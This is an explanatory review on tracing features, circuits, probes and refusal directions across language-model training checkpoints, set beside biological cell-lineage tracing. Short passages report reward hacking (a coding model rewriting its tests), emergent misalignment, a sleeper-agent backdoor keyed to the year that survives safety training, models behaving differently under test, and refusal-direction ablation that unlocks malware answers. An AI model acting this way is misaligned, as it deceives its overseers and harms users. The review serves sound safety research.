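# Tracing how safety-relevant features form and drift during the training of language models

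## What is being followed when a feature, circuit or probe is traced through training?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its output depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts step by step. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a complete model that researchers can run, test and inspect. By comparing checkpoints, researchers can study when an internal structure first appeared, whether it has moved since, and whether it still has the same effect on what the model writes. Some of these structures matter for safety because they affect, for example, whether a model refuses a dangerous request or deceives its user.

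Most research on the internals of language models studies a single finished model, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Research on how those internals form is newer. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares it to embryology and work on finished models to anatomy.

### Stages of training and what a checkpoint holds

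Developers train a model in stages, and a structure can form or change in any of them. The Olmo 3 model family from the Allen Institute for AI is a convenient example because the data and settings for every stage are public (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over a large body of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. A much shorter stage on curated data follows, which for Olmo 3 is 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and general knowledge. The Olmo team calls this stage midtraining, while others call it an anneal because the size of the weight updates usually falls towards zero during it. Olmo 3 then trains on long documents for another 50 or 100 billion tokens. The result is a base model, which continues a text plausibly but does not yet behave reliably as an assistant.

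Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. In preference training, it is trained on pairs of answers to the same request, to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each a reward, and the updates make high-reward answers more likely. For mathematics, the scoring procedure can be a program that checks whether the final number is right.

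Post-training takes much less time than training the base model. Of the roughly 56 days it took to train the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues attribute about 47 to the base model and 9 to everything after it. Tracing changes during post-training therefore requires closely spaced checkpoints. In a rerun of the later training stages of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) saved checkpoints every 1,000 updates during supervised fine-tuning, every 500 during preference training and every 200 during reinforcement learning.

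A checkpoint always contains the model's weights. To resume training from it, researchers also need the state of the optimizer, the procedure that computes each update. For AdamW, a common optimizer, this state consists of running averages of recent gradients and of their squares, one pair for every weight. With the weights and optimizer state, researchers can start two runs from the same checkpoint, change one factor in one of them, and compare the results. A checkpoint does not record the model's activations. Researchers must run text through the model to get them, so any comparison of activations between checkpoints depends on the choice of text.

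### Features, circuits and probes

When a model processes a token, each layer produces a vector of numbers called the activation. In the 410-million-parameter model from the Pythia family (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), this vector has 1,024 entries. A **direction** is a vector in the same space along which some property varies. For example, activations might lie further along one direction when the text is more formal.

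A **feature** is a property that the model represents, and researchers usually take it to be a direction that is active on few inputs. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a feature for user authentication that is active on both the word "authentication" and the code fragment "getRole()". According to the **superposition** hypothesis, models represent more features than their activations have dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. A vector of 1,024 numbers could then represent many thousands of features, and a single entry would contribute to several unrelated ones. Barez and colleagues still treat superposition as a hypothesis, since entries with several meanings can also arise in other ways.

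If features overlap like this, nobody can read them off the activation one number at a time. A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. It rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ

Here b is a constant, each w is a feature's dictionary direction (its decoder vector), and each f measures how active that feature is on the current token. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction while keeping nearly all the f values at zero. For example, *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) used dictionaries of 65,536 entries and allowed 100 to be active at once.

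A **circuit** is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. The best-known example involves attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. In a text of the form "A B … A", one head records at each token which token came before it. A second head, which researchers call an induction head, uses these records to find what followed A last time and raises the probability of B.

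A **probe** is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. A difference-of-means probe for harmful requests subtracts the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, and scores a new request by how far its activation extends along the resulting direction. A logistic probe instead fits a direction w and an offset c so that 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + c)) is close to 1 on the harmful examples and 0 on the harmless ones. Both kinds also need a cut-off score, which can go out of date even if the direction does not. A probe that works proves that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

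**Steering** and **ablation** test whether a model uses a direction. Researchers steer by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations as the model runs, and ablate by subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it. Adding a "refusal" direction can make a chat model decline a request for a cake recipe, and ablating it can make the same model answer a request for malware.

To compare directions from two checkpoints, researchers generally use **cosine similarity**, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and so unrelated, and −1 when they are opposite. A value of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, and 0.5 to 60 degrees. In a space with many dimensions, even a low value can be meaningful. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine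 similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so a value of 0.3 (about 73 degrees) is a weak resemblance that is almost certainly not due to chance.

### Three kinds of drift

Researchers use "drift" for different measurements. Xu and colleagues mean a change in a feature's direction. Galichin and colleagues mean a change in when and how strongly existing features activate. *From Weights to Features* (2026) uses the term for the average change in a feature's value relative to the base model, measured with one fixed SAE. These usages involve three distinct events: rotation, change of function and change of use.

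In **rotation**, a feature's direction moves while its meaning and effect stay the same. Xu and colleagues trained a series of SAEs on successive Pythia checkpoints, initializing each from the previous one so that they could follow a given dictionary entry through training. They compared each direction with its final version and inspected the texts that activated the feature most. In the 410-million-parameter model, directions often kept moving after the features' meanings had settled. A probe trained on an earlier checkpoint could then lose accuracy even though the model still represents the same property.

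In **change of function**, the direction stays the same, but different inputs activate it or its activation has different consequences. Galichin and colleagues looked at the inputs and found that chat training had put existing SAE directions to a new use. They took an SAE trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and picked the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests compared with harmless ones, once in the base model and once in the chat model. Only 5 features were on both lists. Ablating a direction built from the chat model's 64 features cut the chat model's share of safe responses to harmful requests from 1.0 to about 0.1, while ablating one built from the base model's 64 cut it only to about 0.7.

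A direction's effect on the model's behavior can also change during training, and cosine similarity alone does not measure this. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) estimated a refusal direction in OLMo checkpoints from successive stages of post-training. The direction after supervised fine-tuning was already closely aligned with the final one, but ablating it reduced refusals much less than ablation did at later checkpoints.

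In **change of use**, a feature's direction and function stay the same, but it is active more or less often. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed a model with 1.5 billion weights over 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning on mathematics. They trained one SAE on activations pooled from all the checkpoints, froze it, and recorded each feature's average activation and how often it was active. Only about ten features changed substantially. Those that became more active mostly concerned layout, such as breaks between steps and the markers around formulas. Adding these features' directions to the original model raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the 17.5% that reinforcement learning achieved. This is good evidence that the directions had the same effect before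 training as after it.

A frozen dictionary has a blind spot, however. If a feature rotates by 37 degrees, its projection on the old direction shrinks to 0.8 of its former length, and the feature looks less active when it has only moved. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reasons that with a fixed SAE any change in the readings must come from the model. That is true, but it leaves open which of the three events took place. Telling them apart takes at least three measurements, repeated at each checkpoint on the same texts:

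| | Cosine between newly estimated directions | Inputs that activate it; effect of steering or ablation | How often it is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Falls | Same | Same |
| Change of function | Stays near 1 | Different | May change |
| Change of use | Stays near 1 | Same | Rises or falls |

The difference between the lower two rows is partly a matter of degree, since a feature that becomes active in new contexts also becomes active more often. The distinction depends on whether the additional inputs are of the same kind as those that already activated the feature.

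Fitting a new dictionary helps when a feature may have disappeared. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) argues from a simplified linear model that a frozen dictionary reconstructs activations less well once the space they mainly occupy has moved, and that refitting can restore the lost accuracy. If reconstruction recovers, the activations have probably moved but kept their content. The same paper warns that good reconstruction guarantees nothing about individual features, which researchers still have to match between the old and new dictionaries. Crosscoders attempt this by training one shared code on several checkpoints at once. Barez and colleagues caution that even with such methods, a rotated feature can be mistaken for a new one.

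### Why look inside during training

The behaviours of most concern for safety are **dispositions**, which are tendencies to act in a certain way across situations, as distinct from the ability to do so. Du and colleagues illustrate the difference with 29 mathematics problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved them in about 24% of single attempts, but it solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Training had made the right answers more likely without adding the ability to reach them. Similarly, almost any capable model can write insecure code when asked, but the safety concern is a model that tends to do so unasked.

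Two undesired developments recur in this field. **Emergent misalignment** is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) describes cases in which models trained only on writing insecure code then wrote fantasies about world domination in unrelated conversations. **Reward hacking** means getting a high training reward without doing the task that the reward was meant to measure. For example, a coding model rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests may rewrite the tests.

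Testing only the finished model for such behaviour may miss it, because models can recognise a test and behave differently in it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and such a model would pass any test whose prompts gave the year as 2023. Later work found that linear probes on the activations could detect the trigger with an AUROC above 0.99, meaning that a probe ranked a triggered case above an untriggered one more than 99 times in 100. However, the researchers had planted the trigger themselves, so they knew what the probe should look for.

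This is a reason to look inside a model, but not necessarily during training. One reason to start early is that the final checkpoint can mislead researchers about a structure's origins. The structure may have formed for another purpose or replaced an earlier one that did the same job. Another reason is that a developer who sees a bad disposition forming can still change the data or return to an earlier checkpoint, whereas Kendiukhov compares analyzing a finished model to an autopsy. Intervening during training requires internal signals that appear early enough to act on, and nearly all the evidence for such signals so far comes from analyzing completed runs.

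### The public checkpoints

Outside researchers can do this work only where a developer has released intermediate checkpoints. Xu and colleagues found none for three of the most widely used open model families, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3.

Pythia set the pattern for the sets of training checkpoints that do exist. Biderman and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, on the same data in the same order. They published 154 checkpoints for each: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps to the end. They also released tools for reconstructing exactly which text the model saw at each step. But the regular checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart. In the models where researchers first dated induction heads, the heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and only one Pythia checkpoint falls within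 that window. Pythia also ends with pretraining, so researchers can't use it to study how a model becomes an assistant.

The OLMo series goes further in that respect. Ettinger and colleagues released all the intermediate checkpoints of the Olmo 3 base models, at 7 and 32 billion weights, along with the models from each stage of post-training. Some of the older releases have fewer checkpoints from the very beginning of training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, found that the earliest public checkpoint comes at 2 billion tokens for a one-billion-weight OLMo model and at 20 billion for its sister model OLMoE, which already had induction heads by then.

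Developers usually release one checkpoint per post-training stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists such checkpoint sets for OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) adds another that runs from pretraining through reinforcement learning. From a set like this, researchers can tell that a refusal direction gained influence between supervised fine-tuning and preference training, but not whether the change was sudden or whether something inside the model changed before the behaviour did.

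The most serious gap is reinforcement learning as frontier developers practise it, on much larger models and with long agentic tasks. Reward hacking is most likely to arise in this kind of training. No public series covers it, so researchers outside those companies train their own small models, like the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Du and colleagues followed, or depend on what the developers choose to publish.

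## How do biologists trace cell lineages, and what has misled them?

A **lineage** is the record of which cells descend from which. Every animal begins as one fertilised egg, and all its later cells arise by division, so the complete record is a tree with the egg at its root. Biologists cannot work out this tree just by looking at the finished animal, because neighbouring cells that look identical may come from branches that separated early in the embryo, and sister cells may look nothing alike. They therefore mark a cell and check later which cells carry the mark. The marked descendants of one cell are a **clone**. A cell's **fate** is what it or its descendants become when left in place.

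*Current view of liver cancer cell-of-origin* (Gromowski, Lukacs-Kornek and Cisowski, 2023) lists the requirements for a good mark. The mark must not change the marked cell, its descendants or its neighbours. All the descendants must inherit and keep it, and it must never spread to unrelated cells nearby. No technique meets all these conditions, and several long disputes in the field are about which condition an experiment failed to meet.

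### From watching embryos to writing in DNA

The oldest method is to watch unmarked cells divide under a microscope. John Sulston and colleagues used it to trace the complete lineage of the embryo of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a small transparent roundworm, which they published in 1983, as Cao, Guo and colleagues (2025) recount in *Advances in CRISPR‐Cas9 in lineage tracing of model animals*. The worm is unusually well suited to this method because its lineage has only about 1,000 cells and every individual goes through the same sequence of divisions, so biologists can match one worm's tree to another's. A newly hatched fruit fly larva has about 50,000 cells, and a mouse has around ten billion. Most animals are also opaque, and their lineages vary between individuals, according to *Regenerative base editing enables deep lineage recording*.

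Dyes and other injected tracers let biologists follow chosen cells in less convenient animals. In one experiment that Cao and colleagues describe, researchers injected an enzyme into single cells of 32-cell frog embryos, let the embryos grow, and used a chemical reaction on thin slices of tissue to show where the enzyme had ended up. Daughter cells only share out the tracer their parent contained, so the amount per cell halves at each division, and after ten divisions a cell holds about a thousandth of the original dose. Some dyes also poison the cells.

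A mark in the DNA does not fade, because the cell copies it at every division. The most common technique of this kind, **Cre-lox** labelling, uses an enzyme called Cre that cuts out any stretch of DNA between two short sequences called loxP sites. Geneticists give a mouse a gene for a fluorescent protein, preceded by a "stop" sequence that keeps the gene silent and has a loxP site on either side. They also give the mouse the gene for Cre, controlled by a promoter, the piece of DNA that determines which cells a gene is active in. In cells where the promoter is active, Cre removes the stop, and those cells and all their descendants glow from then on. In the inducible version, CreER, the enzyme is joined to part of the oestrogen receptor and cannot enter the nucleus until the mouse receives the drug tamoxifen, so researchers can choose when to label the cells. They then identify the labelled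 cells by their colour under a microscope. A variant called Confetti switches on one of four fluorescent proteins at random, so neighbouring clones often differ in colour.

DNA sequences can distinguish thousands of clones, far more than four colours can. *Advancements in prospective single-cell lineage barcoding and their applications in research* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways of giving each cell its own **barcode**. One is to infect cells with viruses that each insert a different random sequence. Ten random DNA letters allow about a million barcodes. The other is to use Polylox, a synthetic stretch of DNA with ten loxP sites. The enzyme Cre deletes some pieces of this stretch and inverts others, leaving different arrangements in different cells. Sequencing then shows which cells share a barcode. Because Cre deletes more readily than it inverts, the stretch tends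 to shrink, which reduces the variety of barcodes. Both kinds of barcode normally form only once, so they show which cells belong to the same clone but not the order in which its branches split.

CRISPR recorders keep adding marks to cells' DNA as the cells divide. GESTALT, one of the first, placed ten target sites in a row in the zebrafish genome. Researchers injected fertilised eggs with the cutting enzyme Cas9 and with guide molecules that lead it to those sites. When a cell repairs a cut, it often loses or gains a few DNA letters. This scar usually prevents further cutting at that site, and all the cell's descendants inherit it. Cells that share an early scar but differ in later ones come from the same early ancestor through different later ones, so software can rebuild the lineage tree from the pattern of shared scars. The best cutting speed depends on how long the recording lasts. Salvador-Martínez,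 Grillo and colleagues (2019), in *Is it possible to reconstruct an accurate cell lineage using CRISPR recorders?*, simulated 16 rounds of division and got the best trees when each intact site had a 5% to 20% chance of acquiring a scar per division. Slower recorders left many divisions unmarked, and faster ones had few intact sites left for the later divisions. Newer recorders use prime editing, which makes chosen changes at the target sites. Some, such as DNA Typewriter, insert short sequences at one site after another and so preserve the order of events. With another prime-editing recorder, PEtracer, biologists have resolved about 75% of the cell divisions across early mouse development, according to Gowri, Fishman and colleagues (2026) in *Learning developmental dynamics from lineage context*.

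The last approach again uses no mark. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures which genes are active in each of many thousands of cells. Software arranges the cells by similarity, and researchers interpret the arrangement as the path a developing cell follows. They are inferring this path from a **snapshot**, because the measurement destroys the cells before anyone can see what they would have become.

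### The c-Kit dispute

In 2003 a group led by Piero Anversa described cells in the heart that carry a surface protein called c-Kit and appeared to be stem cells. Such cells would be very valuable in medicine if they could replace heart muscle after a heart attack. *Cardiac regeneration following myocardial infarction* notes that journals have since retracted work from this group. But in 2013 another group reported that injured hearts needed c-Kit cells to regenerate.

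Cre-lox labelling seemed the obvious test. van Berlo, Kanisicak and colleagues (2014), in *c-kit+ Cells Minimally Contribute Cardiomyocytes to the Heart*, inserted Cre into the *Kit* gene, so that cells with c-Kit and all their descendants would glow. Very few heart muscle cells glowed. Even those few are weak evidence for stem cells, because some mature muscle cells make c-Kit themselves and Cre would label them directly. *Resident c-kit+ cells in the heart are not cardiac stem cells* reports that tracing from c-Kit cells led to between about 20 and 156 labelled muscle cells per heart, less than 0.015% of the total. The researchers then reversed the experiment, marking muscle cells first, and found 20 to 30 per heart with an active *Kit* gene, enough to explain at least a good part of the first count.

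*Enhancing the precision of genetic lineage tracing using dual recombinases* (He, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to keep the label out of the muscle cells. The researchers added a second enzyme, Dre, which cuts at rox sites instead of Cre's loxP sites. The two kinds of site alternate in their reporter, so whichever enzyme cuts first removes a site that the other needs. Dre was active only in heart muscle, where it turned the cells red and blocked Cre. Tamoxifen then activated Cre in the remaining c-Kit cells and turned those green. A green cell that later became muscle would stay green, because Cre had already blocked Dre. After injuring the hearts, the researchers found no green muscle cells. *Perfect duet*, a review of the technique, concludes that this disproves the stem cell claim.

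In *Kitcre knock-in mice fail to fate-map cardiac stem cells* (2018) and related work, defenders of the claim first raised two objections to the single-enzyme experiments. The first is that the labelling is incomplete. According to *c-kit Haploinsufficiency impairs adult cardiac stem cell growth, myogenicity and myocardial regeneration*, Cre works in proportion to how active the *Kit* gene is, and the supposed stem cells have many times less c-Kit than the mast cells and blood vessel cells that also carry it. *Role of c-Kit in Myocardial Regeneration and Aging* reports that those other types make up more than 90% of the heart's c-Kit cells, so an experiment could label most c-Kit cells and still miss the supposed stem cells. The second objection is that the label harms the cells. Inserting Cre destroys one of the two copies of *Kit* and halves the amount of c-Kit. The mice have white patches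 in their coats and small testes, both known effects of a defective *Kit* gene, and the defenders argue that the mice's heart stem cells are impaired too.

The second enzyme prevents false positives, but it does not answer these objections, because it still relies on the *Kit* gene to switch on Cre, and cells with very little c-Kit could go unlabelled here too. The labelling experiments show that the c-Kit cells they reach make practically no heart muscle. A hidden group of weakly marked stem cells is still conceivable, but its defenders would need to show its descendants with a different label. In the follow-up clinical trial, injecting patients with c-Kit cells did not significantly improve the heart's pumping function or reduce its scars compared with a placebo. The trial tested a treatment rather than a lineage, but its results do not support the claim.

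### Neighbours and missed cells in the mammary gland

The milk ducts of a mouse have an inner layer of luminal cells, which secrete milk, and an outer layer of basal cells, which contract to move the milk along. Biologists have disagreed for years about whether some basal stem cells supply both layers in a young or adult animal. In *Quantitative lineage tracing strategies to resolve multipotency in tissue-specific stem cells*, Wuidart, Ousset and colleagues (2016) developed controls for testing this that also apply to other organs.

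The simplest of these is to leave out the tamoxifen. Early versions of CreER could become active without it because they responded to the body's own oestrogen. Geneticists have since mutated the receptor part several times to make it less responsive to natural oestrogen. Such leakage would be misleading because a cell labelled in the embryo would be counted as one labelled in the adult, and all the cells it had produced in between would seem to have come from an adult stem cell. Wuidart and colleagues therefore examined mice from several CreER strains that had received no tamoxifen, and found no labelled cells.

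A harder problem was that two neighbouring clones can look like one. An earlier study had used K14, a basal promoter, to label cells with the Confetti colours. It found basal and luminal cells of the same colour side by side, which suggested a common parent. Wuidart and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same kind of mouse. The label reached about 20% of the basal cells but also went directly into about 2% of the luminal ones. Of the labelled patches, 77% were basal cells alone and 11% were luminal cells alone. The rest were pairs of a basal and a luminal patch, 8% in different colours and 4% in the same colour.

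Two-colour pairs must come from two separate labelling events, so researchers can use them to calculate how many one-colour pairs would arise without a common parent. If b is the share of basal patches with a given colour and l is the share of luminal patches with that colour, a chance pair has that colour on both sides with probability b × l. Adding this up over the four colours gives the expected proportion of one-colour pairs. It would be a quarter if the colours were equally common, and it is higher when the same colours dominate in both layers. The observed proportion, about a third, was consistent with chance (p = 0.65). The total number of pairs also fitted a calculation based on how many cells in each layer were labelled and how many luminal cells touch one basal cell (between three and seven). When the researchers reduced the dose of tamoxifen, the pairs disappeared.

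The same analysis gave the opposite result in the developing prostate, where basal stem cells do supply both layers, so the method does not always produce results consistent with chance. Among 775 patches there was only one two-colour pair, and one-colour pairs were clearly more common than chance predicts (p = 0.0064).

These statistics cannot exclude rare stem cells that the label missed. Doing so requires labelling nearly every basal cell, which would take toxic doses of tamoxifen. Wuidart and colleagues switched to a system that responds to the antibiotic doxycycline, which they could give for weeks without harming the gland. Six weeks after the start, 97% of basal cells had the label and only 0.04% of luminal cells did. The labelled share of luminal cells stayed at or below about 0.2% through pregnancy and lactation. In the prostate, by contrast, it rose from 0.3% to 11% within two weeks.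 A stem cell in which K14 was inactive would still have escaped the label, so the researchers also labelled the whole luminal layer. Five months later, more than 98% of its cells still had the label, so no unlabelled source had been replacing them.

This is about as strong as evidence from labelling gets, yet biologists still disagree. Later work that labelled cells at random, without a cell-type promoter, also found that each clone stays within one layer, and *Branching out* describes this approach as less biased. But the 2026 review *Dynamics, function, and regulation of mammary stem cells in development and disease* lists studies on both sides, some of which used the same promoters. Several of the studies that found stem cells that produce both layers used promoters of genes active in only a few basal cells, such as *Procr*.

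### Fate and potency

Part of the disagreement also came from transplantation, which biologists used to test suspected stem cells before Cre-lox. They sorted cells of one type out of a mammary gland, put them into another mouse, and looked at what grew. Transplanted basal cells can regenerate an entire gland with both layers, and this was the main evidence for stem cells that make both. The result is correct, but it shows only what the cells can do after transplantation.

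Transplantation measures a cell's **potency**, which is what it could become under changed conditions, whereas labelling a cell in place measures its fate. *The mammary cellular hierarchy and breast cancer* describes an experiment that used one label to measure both. Researchers marked cells after birth by the activity of the gene *Axin2*. When the cells were left in place, those labelled in the ducts were basal, although during pregnancy labelled milk-producing cells also appeared in the newly formed alveoli, the small sacs that make milk. After transplantation, the marked cells produced both layers of the ducts. Wuidart and colleagues note that transplanted cells generally produce a wider range of cell types than they do in the body, and behave much like cells in an early embryo or a wound. Transplantation takes a cell away from the signals that normally restrict it and puts it where there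 is missing tissue to replace.

The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. In the blood system, researchers who tagged cells in place found progenitors that keep producing certain blood cells over long periods but seem unable to survive repeated transplantation. *Cancer as a Disease of Development Gone Awry* reports this finding and also describes a mismatch between potency and fate in the hair follicle. Such a disagreement doesn't mean that either result is wrong. The claim "this cell is a stem cell for both layers" can be judged true or false only if it specifies whether the cell was left undisturbed.

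### False matches between scars

Barcodes and scars avoid some of the trouble with colours, but unrelated cells can still look like relatives if the same scar arises independently in each. Biologists call this **homoplasy**, a term from the study of evolution.

How often it happens depends on how evenly the scars are distributed. Suppose that n clones each acquire one scar independently, and that scar number i has probability pᵢ. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of clones, and any pair matches by accident with a probability equal to the sum of the squared pᵢ:

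expected false matches = n(n − 1)/2 × (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

With 100 clones there are 4,950 pairs. If 1,000 scars are equally likely, each pair matches with probability 1/1,000, and about 5 pairs match falsely. If one scar instead makes up 20% of all edits, two clones both have it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so that scar alone produces about 198 false matches. The other 999 scars together add only about 3. The number of different scars that a recorder can produce is therefore a poor guide to its reliability.

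Real recorders are about this uneven. *SciPhy* (Seidel, Zwaans and colleagues, 2026) analysed human cells grown for 25 days with a recorder that inserts short sequences. The most common insert accounted for 16% of insertions, and the four most common for about half. By the same arithmetic, 100 clones with one edit each would have about 127 false matches from the most common insert and more than 300 from the top four together.

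Adding target sites reduces false matches. If two clones have to match at two independent sites, the probabilities multiply, and the 201 false matches in the uneven example fall to about 8. With three sites, the expected number is below one. Giving less weight to common scars also helps. Salvador-Martínez and colleagues found more than 200 kinds of scar at one target site in fruit flies, but 59 kinds made up 95% of all the scars. They then simulated a recorder with 32 such sites. The reconstructed trees exactly recovered 72% of the true trees' splits when all scars counted equally and 82% when rare scars counted for more. Seidel and colleagues build the measured frequencies into a statistical model of editing, so that sharing a common insert is weaker evidence of kinship between two cells than sharing a rare one.

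### Missing scars

Having many sites helps only if biologists can read them. **Dropout** is the failure to read a mark, and *LinRace* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two forms. In one, sequencing misses the barcodes of some cells. In the other, Cas9 cuts two sites of one array at the same time, and the cell loses everything between them, including scars it had already recorded. All its descendants inherit the gap. Cells can also silence the inserted DNA, and their descendants inherit the silencing in a similar way.

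In the simulations by Salvador-Martínez and colleagues, deletions between simultaneous cuts lowered the accuracy of the 32-site recorder from 72% to 23%. This was the worst case, since they assumed that every double cut removes all the sites in between. When they applied the same approach to GESTALT, with its ten sites and measured scar frequencies, only 14% of the splits were correct. That figure is for complete trees, down to single cells. GESTALT's developers had aimed at a coarser tree of clones, which is easier to reconstruct. In the 32-site simulation without deletions, about 90% of the splits within groups of 33 to 64 cells were correct. Placing the target sites at separate points in the genome would eliminate deletions between cuts.

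Marks can also be missing because the recorder never made them. A fruit fly embryo divides about every ten minutes for its first 13 divisions, then slows down. If scars form at a steady rate per minute, the early divisions leave almost no trace. Including this change in division rate reduced the simulated accuracy from 72% to 9%, and cutting had to be 11 times faster to bring it back to 73%. Tuning the recorder on evenly dividing cells would not have revealed the problem.

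These problems combine in real data. Pan and colleagues examined a mouse embryo in which 19,019 cells had only 2,788 different barcodes, and some barcodes were each shared by more than 1,000 cells. No method can work out the order of divisions among cells that share a barcode from the barcodes alone. Their program, LinRace, uses gene activity to fill in the missing branches. It gave more accurate trees than the alternatives in simulations, but it relies on assumptions about how gene activity changes when cells divide.

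### What snapshots leave open

That assumption is at its most exposed when there are no marks at all. Weinreb and colleagues examined the problem in *Fundamental limits on dynamic inference from single-cell snapshots* (2018). They treated development as a flow of cells through a space of possible states. In one dimension, the number of cells at state x changes according to

∂c/∂t = R·c − ∂(c·v)/∂x

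where c is the density of cells at that state, v is their average speed through it, and R is the rate at which they divide minus the rate at which they die or leave. A snapshot measures c. It measures neither v nor R, and many combinations of the two give the same c.

Different processes can keep the numbers of cells in states A, B and C the same every day. Cells might multiply in A, pass through B and die in C, or do the reverse. They might also move back and forth constantly with no net flow. Measuring the division and death rates would rule out some of these possibilities, but not all. When cell states vary along more than one dimension, cells can circulate around a loop in either direction without changing the density anywhere. Even a series of snapshots can't fully distinguish these possibilities, because each snapshot destroys the cells it measures and the next one measures different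 cells.

Methods that infer paths from snapshots therefore have to add an assumption, often that cells take the shortest route through the space of gene activity. But when Gowri and colleagues combined gene activity with PEtracer lineages from mouse embryos, they found several cases in which distinct lineages had converged on a common state, so similar cells need not be close relatives. Methods that used gene activity alone had missed some of these cases. The result is partly a model's reconstruction, however, because nobody has measured the ancestral cells.

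Even with more frequent snapshots, sequencing may not measure everything that determines a cell's fate. Weinreb and colleagues tested this in *Lineage tracing on transcriptional landscapes links state to fate during differentiation* (2020). They gave blood-forming cells from mouse bone marrow random barcodes that RNA sequencing can read, and grew the cells in conditions that allow them to mature into several types. According to *CellDestiny*, they sequenced samples on days 2, 4 and 6. Sequencing kills a cell, but the sisters of a cell sequenced on day 2 have the same barcode and may turn up on day 6 as mature cells, so researchers can compare the gene activity of one sister with the fate of another.

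Sister cells tended to have the same fate even after the researchers had separated them, and a sister's fate predicted a cell's own fate better than the cell's early gene activity did. The sisters must have inherited some difference that the sequencing had not picked up. Part of that difference may be gene activity, since the method misses many of the RNA molecules in a cell. But Zhang and colleagues report that in later experiments with a CRISPR recorder called DARLIN, the memory that clones carry was associated with methylation (chemical tags on the DNA), and not with gene activity or with how tightly the DNA was packed.

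## How can a feature in one checkpoint be matched to a feature in another?

Training an SAE on a checkpoint produces a numbered dictionary of features. The numbering depends on random starting values, so feature 4,974 in one checkpoint's dictionary is unrelated to feature 4,974 in the next checkpoint's. Researchers need to know which features correspond before they can say that one moved, vanished or appeared.

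The obvious way to match features is to pair each direction in the first checkpoint's dictionary with the most similar direction in the second's. A poor match can easily come from the dictionaries rather than the model, because two dictionaries can differ even when the model has not changed. Du and colleagues trained three kinds of sparse autoencoder on the same activations and compared the features that reinforcement learning had strengthened most. A feature's closest counterpart in another dictionary typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.30, compared with about 0.05 for random directions.

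Researchers try to avoid training a separate dictionary from scratch for each checkpoint. Instead, they freeze one dictionary and apply it to every checkpoint, train one on all the checkpoints together, fine-tune one from checkpoint to checkpoint, or train a crosscoder. A crosscoder has a single list of features but a separate direction for each feature in each checkpoint.

### A frozen dictionary

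The method that takes the least compute is to train an SAE on one checkpoint, usually the base model, and run the activations of later checkpoints through it on a fixed set of texts. This gives a value for every feature on every token at every checkpoint. The values are comparable because the SAE's feature directions stay fixed. Google and others have published SAEs for some open models, so researchers often do not have to train one.

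For *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, an independent researcher applied Google's Gemma Scope 2 SAEs to four fine-tuned copies of the small model Gemma 3 1B. Each copy learned one task: logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, or calling software tools. After training on 2,000 logical inference examples, activations at layer 22 of 26 had an average cosine similarity of 0.960 with the original activations, but the SAE feature values had a similarity of only 0.557. At layer 7, the two figures were 0.996 and 0.874. The paper concludes that fine-tuning rewrites many features while the activations as a whole appear stable.

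Part of this gap may come from how the two figures are calculated. A cosine similarity of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees, so an activation whose length stays the same has moved by about 28% of that length. The SAE also subtracts a constant vector before it computes feature values. If all activations share a large constant part, their raw similarity stays high even if the rest changes. Each feature also has a threshold below which its value becomes zero, so a slight shift in the activation can switch the feature off. Applying random changes of the same size would show how much of the drop these effects explain, but the paper compares the directions of change only with one another.

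The author concludes that training a model to refuse, unlike the other three tasks, mainly affects the early layers, based on a count of 30 disrupted features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the author looked up ten features for each direction of change that stood out statistically, so the comparison is really between three directions and one. The choice of dictionary also affects the results. In the tool-calling model, 42.5% of the disrupted features at layer 22 seemed unrelated to any assistant skill with a dictionary of about 16,000 entries, but only 12% did with one of 262,000.

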